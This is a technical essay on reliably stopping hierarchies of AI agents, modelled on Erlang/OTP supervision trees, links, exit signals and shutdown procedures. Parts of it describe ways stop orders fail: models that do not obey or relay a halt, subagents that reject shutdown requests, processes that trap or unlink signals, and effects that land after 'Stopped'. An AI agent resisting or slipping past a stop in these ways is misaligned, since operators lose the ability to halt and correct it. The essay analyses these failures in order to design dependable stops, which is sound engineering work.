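# Erlang supervision trees and linked termination as a model for stopping hierarchies of AI agents

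## Stopping an agent and everything it started

A supervision tree arranges a running program's processes so that each has one supervisor above it, up to a single root. A supervisor only starts the processes below it, watches them, restarts those that fail and stops them on request. Engineers at the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson developed this arrangement for telephone exchanges, along with the programming language Erlang and its standard libraries, OTP (the Open Telecom Platform). In an Erlang system, an operator can shut down a whole branch with one order to the supervisor at its head. The supervisors below pass the order down without relying on the code that does the branch's work.

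Programs built on language models now branch in the same way, which raises the question of whether one order can stop them as completely. An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's replies. The model only produces text. Ordinary code, called the agent runtime, sends each request, runs the commands in the reply and returns the results to the model. The runtime also starts agents and can end them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out thirty decisions that the builders of such code have to make and rarely write down, including what Stop should mean.

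An agent that isn't interrupted usually stops when the model's output looks finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares seventeen widely used frameworks for building agents, picked for coverage rather than sampled. In thirteen of them, the signal that ends the loop comes from the model's output. In three, the runtime controls the signal, and the evidence on the last was incomplete. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, treats a reply as final when it consists of text of the expected type and doesn't call a tool. An operator who wants to end the loop early can either get the model to finish or bypass the model.

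### Seven agents, one command and one remote job

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands parts of it to other agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent started. Take an orchestrator that has started two lead agents, each of which has started two subagents:

```
orchestrator
├── lead A
│   ├── subagent A1
│   └── subagent A2 ──> shell command, 30 seconds long
└── lead B
    ├── subagent B1 ──> job in a remote queue
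    └── subagent B2
```

The leads are both subagents and orchestrators, but the name "lead" distinguishes the middle row from the other two. Subagent A2 is a few seconds into a shell command that will write to a database when it finishes. Subagent B1 has queued a job on someone else's servers and is waiting for the result. A1 and B2 are in the middle of model replies. At this moment the operator notices that the orchestrator has misread the task, and presses Stop.

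A process is a running instance of a program that the underlying system, usually the operating system, can start and end as a unit. Erlang has its own, much lighter processes, which belong to the language rather than the operating system (Armstrong, 2007, *A History of Erlang*). A process that starts another is its parent, and the new process is its child. The same terms apply to agents. An orphan is a process or task that keeps running after whatever started it has ended.

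The tree of agents need not match the tree of processes. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an experimental feature, off by default, in which one lead session starts others as teammates. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the teammates run inside the lead's terminal unless the user gives each its own pane. The seven agents could therefore share one operating-system process or each have their own. A2's shell command is a process but not an agent. B1's job is not an agent either, and it does not appear in any list of processes on the operator's machine.

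### Two routes for the order

One way to stop the hierarchy is a relayed stop, in which the order reaches a subagent only if the model above passes it on. The operator's message goes first to the orchestrator. According to Joshi, runtimes usually either hold a message that arrives during work until the next turn or add it to the running turn at the next step. If the orchestrator's current step is to wait for both leads to report, it will not see the message until they have finished. It must then treat the message as an order to stop everything, rather than a remark about its own part of the task, and write a stop message to each lead. The leads must do the same for their subagents. In all, seven models must obey the order, and three of them must also relay it.

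Suppose that each model obeys and relays a stop order with probability *p*, independently of the others. The orchestrator then stops with probability *p*, each of the two leads with *p*², and each of the four subagents with *p*³, so agents deeper in the tree are less likely to stop. The expected number of agents that stop is *p* + 2*p*² + 4*p*³, and the chance that all seven stop is *p*⁷. With *p* at 0.95, about 6.2 agents stop on average, but the whole tree stops only 70 percent of the time. With *p* at 0.99, it stops 93 percent of the time. The independence assumption is unrealistic, since the seven agents may well run on the same model and fail in the same situations. These values of *p* are assumed rather than measured, but researchers have begun to measure obedience. For *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), they sent a halt to an agent in the middle of a server check and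 counted the commands it still ran.

In Claude Code's agent teams, the user can ask the lead to shut down a teammate. The lead then sends the teammate a shutdown request, and the teammate can either approve it and exit or reject it and explain why. Giving the teammate this choice is sensible because one that is halfway through a set of edits can leave the files in a usable state, and an objection may contain something the user did not know. But the procedure is weak as an emergency stop because it needs the consent of the agent that has gone wrong. The user can also stop a teammate more directly by selecting it in the panel and pressing `x`. This key acts on the selected teammate, and its description includes no approval step.

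The other route leaves the models out. In a structural stop, the runtime or the operating system applies the order to the whole tree, whatever any model decides. For the seven agents it would go roughly as follows:

1. Each time an agent starts another agent or a command, the runtime records which one started which.
2. When the operator presses Stop, the runtime first closes the entrance: from then on it starts no tool, sends no model request and creates no agent anywhere in the tree.
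3. It goes through the record and ends all seven loops. The half-written replies of A1 and B2 go no further.
4. It kills A2's shell command, together with any processes that the command has started in its turn.
5. It checks that they have gone, and only then reports.

The order of the steps matters. If the runtime killed A1 before closing the entrance, lead A might see a failed subagent and start a replacement, since handling failed subagents is part of its task. Joshi makes the closed entrance the core of his rule for Stop: after the runtime accepts a stop, no tool starts and no model request goes out. He lists two ways for the runtime to check for a stop. It can check once per step, which may let a tool start after the stop, or before every tool start and every new request, which prevents this but requires more checks. His second rule is that stopping a parent also stops its helpers (his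 word for subagents) and records who stopped them.

Stopping an agent and everything it started requires the record from step 1. For example, in A2A, a protocol by which agents hand tasks to one another, cancellation applies to individual tasks (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026, *Airlock*). Anyone who wants to stop seven agents working on seven tasks therefore needs a list of all seven tasks.

The drawback of a structural stop is that killing a command abandons its unfinished work, and a half-done migration may be worse than either a finished one or none. The usual compromise is to ask the process to stop and give it a grace period to clean up. If it is still running when the period ends, the system kills it. The stop is still structural because this last step needs no cooperation from the process.

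### Four meanings of "stopped"

Two seconds after the operator presses the button, the screen reads "Stopped". That word can stand for at least four different states of affairs.

| What "stopped" means | What is true of the seven-agent tree | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The request was accepted | The orchestrator or the runtime has the order | Anything; all seven agents may still be at work |
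| The process has ended | The process that received the order is gone | Its children run on as orphans, A2's command among them |
| Its descendants have ended | All seven agents and the shell command are gone | B1's remote job runs an hour later |
| No further external action can land | Nothing the run set going can still change anything outside it | Nothing new, though earlier changes remain |

Interfaces tend to report the top row, delivery, since it is the only one that can be confirmed immediately. In Claude Code's agent teams, each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on disk, and the sender of a shutdown request gets confirmation when the write to that file succeeds. This confirms that the request was delivered, but not that the recipient has read it or agreed to shut down.

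Joshi observed the gap between "accepted" and "ended" with a command much like A2's. He pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in his own runtime, using the mode that runs a single task and exits. The tool call immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect. The runtime's process waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which conventionally signals success. This happened in three runs out of three. When the engine (the process that runs the loop) crashed, the command stopped too, also in three runs out of three. Six runs of one program by its own author don't establish how common the fault is, but they do show that a runtime can report a command as aborted while it is still running.

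Joshi's command was not strictly an orphan, since its parent process stayed alive and waited for it. The tool call was reported as ended, but the command was still running. An operator who trusted the message and restarted the task could have had two copies of the command writing to the same database.

Unlike the other rows of the table, the bottom row concerns the world outside the tree. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) states the condition that once the caller has observed a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run takes place. He dates an effect from its commit point, after which the tool can no longer take the action back by itself, such as the moment it hands an e-mail over for delivery. An action that takes effect after the operator has read "Stopped" is a late effect. Khan notes that operators infer this guarantee from the names and documentation of the controls, though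 nobody promises it as a formal specification. In tests of six widely used frameworks, he found late effects after cancellation.

At most the first three rows of the table are cumulative, with each including the one above. Every process in the tree can be dead while B1's job sits in its queue, waiting for a free machine. Conversely, all seven agents could keep running and calling their models while something outside them blocked every action they attempted and withdrew whatever was still pending. The only effect would be that the operator paid for the tokens. Killing processes, which supervision trees do, is therefore a separate job from blocking effects.

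### From telephone exchanges to supervision trees

Erlang began in 1986 at Ericsson's computer science laboratory as a search for a better way to program telephone systems. A single switch handled tens or hundreds of thousands of calls at once, and its software had to keep running for years, through upgrades and faults. Erlang's designers kept the principle from Ericsson's earlier exchanges that a failure should affect only the call in which it occurs.

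Armstrong recalls that in analogue exchanges, three wires ran to each telephone, and one of them, the C wire, continued through all the relays that took part in a call. Whether something went wrong or either party simply hung up, the exchange grounded the C wire, which released everything connected to it. Armstrong's colleague Mike Williams modelled the links between Erlang processes on this wire. When a process ends, an exit signal travels along its links. Links let a programmer build a set of processes that are either all alive or all dead.

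OTP followed in the mid-1990s. A huge project for a next-generation switch collapsed in 1995, Ericsson restarted it in Erlang, and a new group consolidated the libraries. The resulting switch, the AXD301, had over 1.7 million lines of Erlang code by 2003. Armstrong's doctoral thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003), later set out the principles behind what he and his colleagues had built. Engineers already knew how to survive broken hardware by installing a second machine, but, as Armstrong remarked when he announced the thesis, a second copy of faulty software does not help at all.

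Armstrong accepted that programs contain errors and separated the code that does the work from the code that repairs failures, an approach known by the slogan "let it crash". Suppose a function translates the instruction "load" into 1 and "store" into 2, and someone passes it "jump". A defensive programmer would add a branch for unknown instructions, but the specification doesn't define what that branch should do. Armstrong advises leaving it out. The process then ends, and another process, unaffected by the error, deals with the consequences. According to lecture slides from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, stopping a malfunctioning program is better because letting it continue could do more damage.

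In Armstrong's thesis, workers are processes that do the job and supervisors are processes that deal with failure. Each supervisor has a specification of how to start, stop and restart each of its children. In the simplest kind of tree, a supervisor tries to restart any child that dies, and its rule for stopping is: "If my parent stops me then I should stop all my children."

Erlang was designed for fault tolerance, and its approach to recovery depends on stopping processes reliably. When several children rely on one another, the thesis prescribes a supervisor that, when one dies, stops all the rest, healthy or not, and then restarts the whole group. Any old process that survived the stop would run alongside its replacement.

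The two rules also mean that an operator has to send a stop order to the worker's supervisor, or to the root if everything is to stop. If the operator kills the worker directly, its supervisor treats the abnormal exit as a fault and may well restart the worker.

In the seven-agent tree, the orchestrator and the two leads sit where Erlang would have supervisors, but all three are workers in Armstrong's sense. They interpret the task, call a model and make mistakes. In a relayed stop, they are also the only means of stopping the agents below them. Armstrong kept work and supervision in separate processes so that an error in the work could not disable error recovery.

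## Links and exit signals in Erlang

Erlang processes share no memory. They exchange data only by sending messages, whose contents the runtime copies. Armstrong asks programmers to think of each process as if it ran on its own computer. An error in one process therefore cannot corrupt another's data. Isolation also makes it safer to kill a process at an arbitrary moment, because the killed process cannot leave another's memory half-written.

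By default, an Erlang process that ends does not affect other processes, including those it started. A programmer who wants a whole group of processes to end together has to link them.

### Starting a process with and without a link

The function `spawn` starts a process and returns its process identifier, or pid, which other processes need to send it anything. It does not link the new process to its creator, so if the creator later crashes, the new process receives no signal and keeps running. Armstrong wanted pids to be impossible to guess, so that a process could interact only with those whose pids it held. If only the creator held the new pid, the rest of the program cannot send the new process a stop order after the crash.

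The function `spawn_link` starts a process and links it to its creator. According to the *Processes* chapter of the current Erlang/OTP reference manual, the runtime does both in one indivisible step, so the new process never runs without the link.

Calling `spawn` and then `link` leaves a gap between the two calls. The new process may die in that gap, for instance because its code is in a module that doesn't exist, and Armstrong gives this rare error as the reason for adding `spawn_link`. If the dead process was local, the call to `link` normally fails with the reason `noproc`, according to slides from the consultancy Erlang Solutions, so the creator never receives the real exit reason. For stopping, it matters more if the creator dies in the gap, because the new process then keeps running with no link to anything. An agent runtime that starts a subagent before recording its parent has the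 same gap.

A link works in both directions, and two processes can have only one between them. Either process can remove it by calling `unlink`. Links therefore suit processes that are meant to end together, but they cannot ensure this if the code of one process removes the link. An agent runtime would have to prevent the model's tools from calling its equivalent of `unlink`.

### What happens when an exit signal arrives

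Every process ends with an exit reason. A process that has no more code to run ends with the reason `normal`. A run-time error, such as a division by zero, produces a reason that describes the error. A process can also end itself with any reason by calling `exit(Reason)`. In each case, the runtime sends an exit signal with that reason along all the process's links.

A process can also send an exit signal directly to any process whose pid it holds. The two processes need not be linked, and the sender stays alive. The call is `exit_signal(Pid, Reason)`, but for decades it was `exit(Pid, Reason)`, which is easy to confuse with `exit(Reason)`. In the mailing list post *Strange behaviour of exit(kill)*, Hoguin (2015) quotes a user who had always assumed that one was shorthand for the other and who proposed renaming the direct call `send_exit_signal`. Erlang/OTP (2026) introduced the new name with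 release 29 in May and plans to deprecate the old one in release 30.

By default, an exit signal with any reason other than `normal` ends the receiver. A process can change this by trapping exits, a setting that makes the runtime convert exit signals into ordinary messages of the form `{'EXIT', Sender, Reason}`. The result then depends on the reason, the route and the setting:

| Exit reason | Route | Receiver not trapping exits | Receiver trapping exits |
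|---|---|---|---|
| `normal` | over a link | no effect | gets a message with reason `normal` |
| `normal` | sent directly | no effect | gets a message with reason `normal` |
| any other | over a link | ends with the same reason | gets a message with that reason |
| any other | sent directly | ends with the same reason | gets a message with that reason |
| `kill` | over a link | ends with reason `kill` | gets a message with reason `kill` |
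| `kill` | sent directly | ends with reason `killed` | ends with reason `killed` |

The rows for links apply only if the link still exists when the signal arrives. If either side has removed the link by then, the runtime drops the signal.

If a process isn't trapping exits, the runtime can act on the exit signal at any point in the process's execution, whether or not the process is waiting for a message. Even an endless loop in Erlang cannot prevent this. Once marked as exiting, the process runs no more Erlang code. An agent loop written as such a process would end mid-step, without waiting for the model's reply.

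When a process traps exits, the exit message joins the end of its queue, and the process keeps working until its own code reads the message and acts on it. This is cooperative cancellation, in which a stop takes effect only when the running code checks for one. Since release 28, a process can ask the runtime to place exit messages from a particular link ahead of ordinary ones. This shortens the wait in a long queue, but the process must still read the message before it can act on it.

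Trapping exits also lets a server recover resources from clients that crash. Erlang/OTP's *Error Handling*, part of an introductory course, describes a server that allocates resources to clients. The server links itself to a client while the client holds a resource, and removes the link when the client returns the resource. If the client crashes first, the server receives an exit message and takes back the resource, which would otherwise stay allocated forever. If the server were not trapping exits, the crash would terminate the server too.

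The rule most likely to catch out agent builders is that a process that exits with reason `normal` doesn't end the processes linked to it. If the orchestrator from the earlier example decided too soon that the task was done and its process exited normally, both leads would carry on despite being linked to it. Most frameworks end an agent's loop when the model's output looks finished, so this would happen in everyday use, not only after rare faults. To prevent it, the runtime would have to stop the subagents before letting the parent finish, or end the parent with a reason other than `normal`.

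### Why `kill` becomes `killed`

A process that traps exits can ignore a stop request indefinitely, so Erlang needs a signal that no process can trap. A `kill` signal sent directly to a process ends it whatever its settings, much as SIGKILL does in Unix, and gives it no chance to run cleanup code. Armstrong describes `kill` as the way to end processes that don't terminate on request.

A process terminated by a `kill` signal exits with the reason `killed`, which the runtime sends to its linked processes. They handle `killed` like any other abnormal exit reason. Those that aren't trapping exits terminate, and the rest receive it as a message, so only the process that the sender named is unable to trap the signal.

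Suppose instead that `kill` remained untrappable as it travelled along links. In the seven-agent tree, with each agent linked to its parent, an operator who killed subagent A2 would also kill lead A, because links work in both directions. The signal would then kill the orchestrator, lead B and everything below lead B, even if they trapped exits. The same would happen in a supervision tree, where supervisors survive their children's failures only because they trap exits. One forced kill at the bottom would end every process connected to it, including the supervisors responsible for restarting it.

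Erlang's own documentation has explained the change of name from `kill` to `killed` in two ways. In the copy packaged with the Linux distribution openSUSE, the new name is meant to keep the `kill` signal from cascading to all linked processes. Lukaszczyk, in *The trappable :kill signal*, quotes a more modest version, in which `killed` is a hint to linked processes that a process they were linked to was killed from outside. Winblad (2020), in *erlang module doc*, proposed a more accurate description of the direct call.

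A process that ends itself with `exit(kill)` sends the reason `kill` unchanged to its linked processes, and those that trap exits survive. Lukaszczyk shows this with two pairs of processes in Elixir, which runs on the same virtual machine as Erlang. In one pair the inner process ends itself with `kill`, and in the other the outer process kills it. The outer process survives both times, but it receives the reason `kill` in the first pair and `killed` in the second. A process can trap any exit signal that arrives over a link, and this rule is what prevents a cascade. The Erlang/OTP manual lists the difference between `kill` sent over a link and `kill` sent directly among the language's irregularities, and adds that removing them now would break too much existing code.

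### Four linked processes

Take four processes in a chain, of which only R traps exits:

```
P ─── Q ─── R ─── S
            │
            └ traps exits
```

Now end P in three ways, starting each time with all four alive:

| What happens to P | Q | R | S | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It finishes its work (`normal`) | ignores the signal | receives nothing | receives nothing | Q, R, S |
| It divides by zero (an error) | ends with the same error | gets a message | receives nothing | R, S |
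| Another process sends it `kill` | ends with reason `killed` | gets a message | receives nothing | R, S |

In the first case Q keeps running, so it sends nothing to R. In the other two, Q ends and sends its own exit signal to R. The message R reads names Q as the sender, because R has no link to P. It carries Q's exit reason unchanged but doesn't identify the process where the trouble began.

The result changes when the signals go to R. If another process sends R an ordinary reason such as `shutdown`, R receives it as a message, and all four processes keep running until R's code acts on it. If another process sends R `kill`, R ends even though it traps exits. Q and S then receive `killed` and end, and P ends after Q. If R finishes its work normally, the other three keep running. P and Q are still linked, but S no longer has any links, so it will keep running even if P and Q end.

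If S also traps exits, it survives when R is sent `kill`, because the signal that reaches S over the link has the reason `killed`, which S can trap. Killing the process at the head of a group therefore ends the rest of the group only as far as the first process on each branch that traps exits. To be certain of ending them all, something has to send `kill` to each remaining process, which requires knowing their pids. An OTP supervisor keeps a list of pids and works through it in order.

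### Watching without a link

A link is the wrong tool when only one of two processes should depend on the other. Armstrong's example is a server in the middle of long sessions with many clients. If the server crashes, its clients should end too, but if one client crashes, the server should keep running.

Erlang uses monitors for one-way observation. Process A calls `monitor(process, B)` and gets back a reference. When B ends, A receives an ordinary message of the form `{'DOWN', Ref, process, B, Reason}`. If B doesn't exist, the message arrives immediately with the reason `noproc`. A doesn't need to trap exits to receive the message, and B is unaffected if A ends. Several processes can monitor B, and one process can monitor it several times, with each monitor producing its own message.

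A monitor can show that a process has stopped, though it cannot stop one. The runtime releases what the process held in the Erlang system, such as its registered name and its tables of stored data, before sending the `'DOWN'` message. A program could therefore monitor each process, send the stop order, and display "Stopped" only after all the `'DOWN'` messages have arrived. An `'EXIT'` message is weaker evidence, because a live process can cause one by sending an exit signal directly. Armstrong notes that programmers can use this to fake a process's death, and a footnote of his calls it a feature rather than a bug.

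Some of a process's work can continue even after a `'DOWN'` message reports that the process has exited. Erlang programs can call functions written in a language such as C, which the processor executes directly. If an exit signal arrives during certain long-running calls to these functions, the runtime marks the process as exiting and releases its resources, but it cannot force the called code to stop. It tries to limit the damage, for instance by disabling the function that such code uses to send messages, but otherwise relies on the code to check whether the process has exited.

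### When the other machine goes silent

Links and monitors also work between machines. Each running Erlang system is a node, and a process on one node can link to a process on another. From another machine, a process that has died looks the same as one that can't be reached. This problem doesn't arise when both processes run on the same machine.

When two nodes lose their connection, a process linked across it receives an exit signal with the reason `noconnection`. Like any other abnormal reason, this terminates a receiver that isn't trapping exits. The signal carries the remote process's pid as its sender, although that process may never have sent anything. According to the manual, the remote process might still be alive, and Armstrong likewise cautions in his thesis that a program may be told a process has died when it is the network that has failed.

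Suppose lead B from the seven-agent tree is an Erlang process on a second machine, linked to the orchestrator on the first. The orchestrator, which traps exits, receives an exit message with the reason `noconnection`. The second machine may have lost power, killing lead B, or only the cable between the machines may have failed, leaving lead B writing to a database that it reaches by another route. The orchestrator would receive the same message in either case. If the orchestrator's side then starts a new lead B elsewhere, two copies may end up doing the same work.

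The link runs both ways, so lead B should also get a `noconnection` signal once its node detects the break, and it will then end unless it traps exits. This is a sensible default for a subagent that has lost contact with its parent. But the operator on the first machine cannot see this happen and cannot tell when the second node will detect the break.

Sending a stop order across the broken connection doesn't settle the question either. Erlang guarantees that signals from one sender to one receiver arrive in the order they were sent, if they arrive. It sets no limit on how long they take, and signals can be lost when a connection fails. According to Erlang/OTP's *Patch Package* for release 21, a call that sends an exit signal to an unconnected node used to wait until the connection attempt had succeeded or failed. Since that release, the call returns as soon as the runtime has queued the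 signal and begun to connect, so a return without an error doesn't show that the order has left the machine.

If a congested connection's outgoing buffer is full, the runtime may suspend the sender until there is room. A program that tells each node in a list to stop, one after another, could hang at the first congested connection, leaving the later nodes without the order. Erlang's `async_dist` setting prevents this suspension for a given process, but memory use can then grow without limit unless the programmer controls the flow of data in some other way.

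An operator who sees `noconnection` therefore doesn't know whether the remote process is still running. To make sure the process does no more harm, someone has to reach the second machine by another route or revoke its access to the database.

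## How an OTP supervisor stops its subtree

An OTP supervisor can stop even children that trap exits, because it keeps a list of the pids of all the children it has started. When it has to stop, it terminates the children on the list one at a time, confirming that each has exited before moving to the next.

To give the seven-agent hierarchy such a list, a programmer could add three supervisors, none of which calls a model:

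```
root supervisor
├── orchestrator
├── branch supervisor A
│   ├── lead A
│   ├── subagent A1
│   └── subagent A2
└── branch supervisor B
    ├── lead B
    ├── subagent B1
    └── subagent B2
```

The orchestrator and the leads are now workers like the four subagents. If lead A needs a subagent, its code calls `start_child` on branch supervisor A, which starts the process and adds its pid to the list. Lead A still decides how to divide the work, but stopping its subagents no longer depends on lead A.

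### The child specification

For each child, the programmer writes a child specification, which sets out how the supervisor should start, restart and stop it. Only two of its seven fields are mandatory: an identifier and the function that starts the child. That function has to link the new process to the supervisor and return its pid. A third field lists code modules for use during upgrades. The remaining four govern how the child ends, and Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a guide for programmers, gives their values:

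| Field | Values | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `restart` | `permanent`: restart after any exit; `transient`: only after an abnormal exit; `temporary`: never | `permanent` |
| `shutdown` | `brutal_kill`: no grace period; a number of milliseconds; `infinity`: wait without limit | 5,000 for a worker, `infinity` for a supervisor |
| `type` | `worker` or `supervisor` | `worker` |
| `significant` | whether the child's own exit can make the supervisor shut down | `false` |

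A `transient` child exits normally if the reason is `normal`, `shutdown` or `{shutdown, Term}`, and abnormally for any other reason.

The defaults suit a telephone exchange, where a server process should always be available, but not an agent with a task to finish. A `permanent` agent that completes its task and exits with reason `normal` would start again from the beginning. Most agents should therefore be `transient` or `temporary`.

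### One child at a time, last started first

A supervisor starts its children in the order of its list and stops them in reverse. The code that Scott and Uhlig (2021), in *Keep supervisor children linked during shutdown*, contributed to OTP shows the procedure for a single child:

1. The supervisor sets a monitor on the child.
2. It sends the child an exit signal with the reason `shutdown`.
3. It waits for the monitor's `'DOWN'` message, for at most the time in the `shutdown` field.
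4. If that time runs out, it sends the untrappable `kill` and waits for the `'DOWN'` message again, now without a limit.
5. It removes the link and goes on to the child that started before this one.

The supervisor exits after its last child has exited. It begins step 5 only once the runtime reports that the child process is dead, rather than assuming that the child has exited.

A child that doesn't trap exits dies at step 2, so only a child that traps them uses the grace period. A process that has to clean up must therefore trap exits and have a suitable `shutdown` time, as Elixir's *Supervisor behaviour* points out. An agent runtime could use the grace period to save a transcript or release a file lock.

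Stopping children in the reverse of their start order lets each child rely on those started before it until it stops. A discussion on the Elixir forum, *Supervised process is being restarted during node shutdown*, involves a program that listed its registry, the process through which others find each other by name, as the last child. The suggested explanation was that the registry stopped first and took down the processes linked to it while their own supervisors were still running, and the suggested fix was to list it first. A process that records which agents are running should be listed first for the same reason.

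Now suppose that all seven agents trap exits and ignore the request. The root supervisor begins with branch supervisor B, which goes through its own three children, and each agent holds up the rest for five seconds:

| Agent | Receives `shutdown` at | Receives `kill` at |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | 0 s | 5 s |
| B1 | 5 s | 10 s |
| lead B | 10 s | 15 s |
| A2 | 15 s | 20 s |
| A1 | 20 s | 25 s |
| lead A | 25 s | 30 s |
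| orchestrator | 30 s | 35 s |

The total is 7 × 5,000 ms, or 35 seconds. It would be the same if all seven were directly under one supervisor, because nesting alone doesn't make the waits overlap.

The orchestrator, whose mistake prompted the stop, keeps working for 30 seconds before it receives any signal. Branch supervisor A receives no signal for the first 15 seconds, during which it keeps restarting failed children and accepting calls to start new ones. OTP's ordered shutdown doesn't begin by blocking new starts across the whole tree, as a structural stop for agents should. Listing the orchestrator last would make it stop first, but it wouldn't help with the leads, which must start before their subagents and therefore stop after them. A runtime that borrowed this procedure would need a separate switch to block new starts before the first child receives its signal.

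### Faster stops

With `brutal_kill`, the supervisor sends `kill` straight away and waits only for the `'DOWN'` message. Erlang/OTP recommends it for a process that has nothing to clean up. An agent killed this way in the middle of a set of edits would leave them half done.

The other way to save time is to let the grace periods overlap. A `simple_one_for_one` supervisor starts with no children and adds them on request, all running the same code with different arguments. Subagents that differ only in their instructions fit this pattern. When stopping, the supervisor sends the signal to all its children at once, starts a single timer for the whole group, and kills any children left when the timer expires. The children clean up in parallel, in no defined order.

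For seven agents that ignore the request, the longest waits compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| All seven stopped one after another | 35 s |
| Each branch stops its three agents together, but the root goes through the branches and the orchestrator in turn | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 s |
| All seven under one `simple_one_for_one` supervisor | 5 s |
| `brutal_kill` throughout | close to zero |

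Of the three arrangements with a grace period, the single group stops the fastest, but unlike the 15-second version, it has no branches. An operator who wanted to stop only lead A and its subagents would have to pick out their pids.

### Why a child supervisor gets unlimited time

A supervisor cannot finish before its children do. Branch supervisor A may need 15 seconds in the sequential version, and a larger branch may need minutes. A supervisor's parent therefore normally waits for it without limit, and the time limits on individual workers keep the total wait finite. Setting a worker's `shutdown` to `infinity` removes that guarantee, and if the worker's cleanup code never returns, the supervisors above it wait forever.

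Suppose a programmer gives branch supervisor A a five-second shutdown limit, the same as every other process. The root sends `shutdown` to supervisor A, which sends `shutdown` to A2, and A2 ignores the signal. Five seconds later, both time limits expire almost together. If the root acts first, it kills supervisor A before supervisor A has killed A2 or sent anything to A1 and lead A.

Until 2021, a supervisor removed its link to a child just before sending it `shutdown`. If the supervisor died between those two steps, the child kept running as an orphan with no link to anything. *Add warning about race condition* (Hansen, 2018) added a caution to the documentation against setting any limit other than `infinity` for a child supervisor. In *Supervisor got noproc (looks like a bug)*, Scott (2021) asked on the Erlang mailing list whether the supervisor had to remove the link at all. It did not,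 and her patch with Uhlig keeps the link until the child has exited. Erlang/OTP's *STDLIB Release Notes* list the orphaned child among the bugs fixed.

The current reference page, Erlang/OTP's *supervisor behaviour*, still gives the warning with its old explanation, and the advice remains sound. With the link in place, A2 now receives an exit signal when its supervisor dies. But A2 traps exits and has already ignored one request, so it may well ignore this signal too.

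Supervisors trap exits, so a supervisor has to read the order to stop before it can act on it. This failed in 2011 on an embedded system, where Robin Haberkorn reported that a supervisor caught in an endless restart loop could not respond to shutdown signals. The child kept crashing in its start function, and the supervisor kept trying to restart it without returning to its messages. In response, Hansen (2011) settled on two changes in *Improving supervisor shutdown procedure*: supervisors would return to their message loop between attempts, and the process that stops whole applications would get a timer. An OTP stop passes down from supervisor to supervisor, much as a relayed stop passes down from model to model, but it is more dependable because each supervisor runs the same short, heavily used code, whatever its workers are doing.

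### Restarts, and when they end

The supervisor's restart strategy determines which other children a failure affects. Suppose A1 crashes and its specification calls for a restart:

- Under `one_for_one`, the default, branch supervisor A restarts only A1.
- Under `rest_for_one`, it first stops the children that started after A1, here A2, and then restarts both.
- Under `one_for_all`, it stops A2 and lead A as well and restarts all three.

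The `one_for_all` and `rest_for_one` strategies stop children using the same procedure as a final shutdown. A `temporary` child is not restarted, even if its supervisor stopped it only because a sibling had failed.

Every supervisor has a restart limit, set by an intensity and a period in seconds, so that a child that crashes immediately after each restart can't keep it busy forever. If the number of restarts within the period exceeds the intensity, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself, with the reason `shutdown`. The defaults are one restart in five seconds in Erlang and three in five seconds in Elixir. The next supervisor up then treats the dead supervisor like any other child. Since `shutdown` counts as a normal exit, the higher supervisor restarts the dead one only if it is a `permanent` child.

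Take the tree above with Erlang's default limits, `one_for_one` at both levels, and every child `permanent` and listed in the program from the start. Subagent A2 has a fault that makes it crash once a second, and all the other processes stop at once when told to:

| Time | Branch supervisor A | Root supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | restarts A2 | does nothing |
| 2 s | exceeds its limit; stops A1 and lead A, then itself | starts a new branch supervisor A, which starts all three agents |
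| 3 s | restarts A2 | does nothing |
| 4 s | exceeds its limit; stops A1 and lead A, then itself | exceeds its own limit; stops branch B and the orchestrator, then itself |

Four crashes of one subagent have ended all seven agents. In general, if the lower supervisor allows *m* restarts and the upper one allows *n*, and all the crashes fall within both supervisors' restart periods, the upper one ends at crash number (*m* + 1)(*n* + 1). The Erlang/OTP guide warns that two levels with a limit of ten each restart a faulty child 100 times, which is slightly low, since the upper supervisor ends at crash 121. With the limit of three that the guide suggests for the top level, it would end at crash 44. Each restart could resend an e-mail or repeat a payment from before the crash.

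A fault that recurs slowly never exceeds the restart limit. An agent that crashes every six seconds has only one restart in any five-second period, so its supervisor will restart it 600 times an hour until someone intervenes. Agents often fail this slowly because they may wait several seconds for a model's reply before reaching the step that fails. The limit is useful only if its period is much longer than one step of the agent's loop.

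### Making a stop last

If an operator sends `kill` directly to A2, branch supervisor A replaces it when it is `permanent` or `transient`, much as Kubernetes recreates a deleted pod. A `temporary` agent is not replaced. If a second `kill` requires another restart within five seconds, it exceeds the default limit and the whole branch shuts down. The root then restarts the branch if the branch supervisor is `permanent`.

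A lasting stop has to go through the supervisor. Calling `terminate_child` runs the shutdown procedure for one child, and the supervisor does not treat the exit as a failure. To stop a whole branch, the operator calls `terminate_child` on the root supervisor and names the branch supervisor as the child.

Even then, the supervisor keeps the specification of a child that isn't `temporary`, and Erlang/OTP notes that it can restart the child later. For instance, a `one_for_all` restart of the group could bring the agent back. A second call, `delete_child`, removes the specification. But if the child was on the list in the program's code, it returns when the supervisor itself restarts, because the new supervisor reads the original list. A restarted supervisor has no record of children added by `start_child`. This helps if they were meant to stay stopped, but it also means that a supervisor crash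 can lose children that should still be running.

Since release 29, an operator can also call `supervisor:stop` on a supervisor. According to the Erlang/OTP release notes, the function is meant for the dynamic parts of a tree and for callers outside that tree. By default, it gives the reason `normal` and waits until the supervisor has ended. If branch supervisor A is `permanent`, the root will restart it, so here too, whether the stop lasts depends on the `restart` field. The caller can limit how long it waits. If that limit expires, the call fails with the reason `timeout`, but the agents may still be running.

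The rule about callers outside the tree matters for agents. Suppose lead A has a tool that stops its own branch by calling `terminate_child` on the root from lead A's process. The call returns only when the branch has ended. If lead A traps exits, the branch can't end while lead A is waiting for the call to return, and this deadlock lasts until lead A's grace period expires and branch supervisor A kills it. In the meantime the root can't answer other calls, including an operator's.

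### When the lead finishes first

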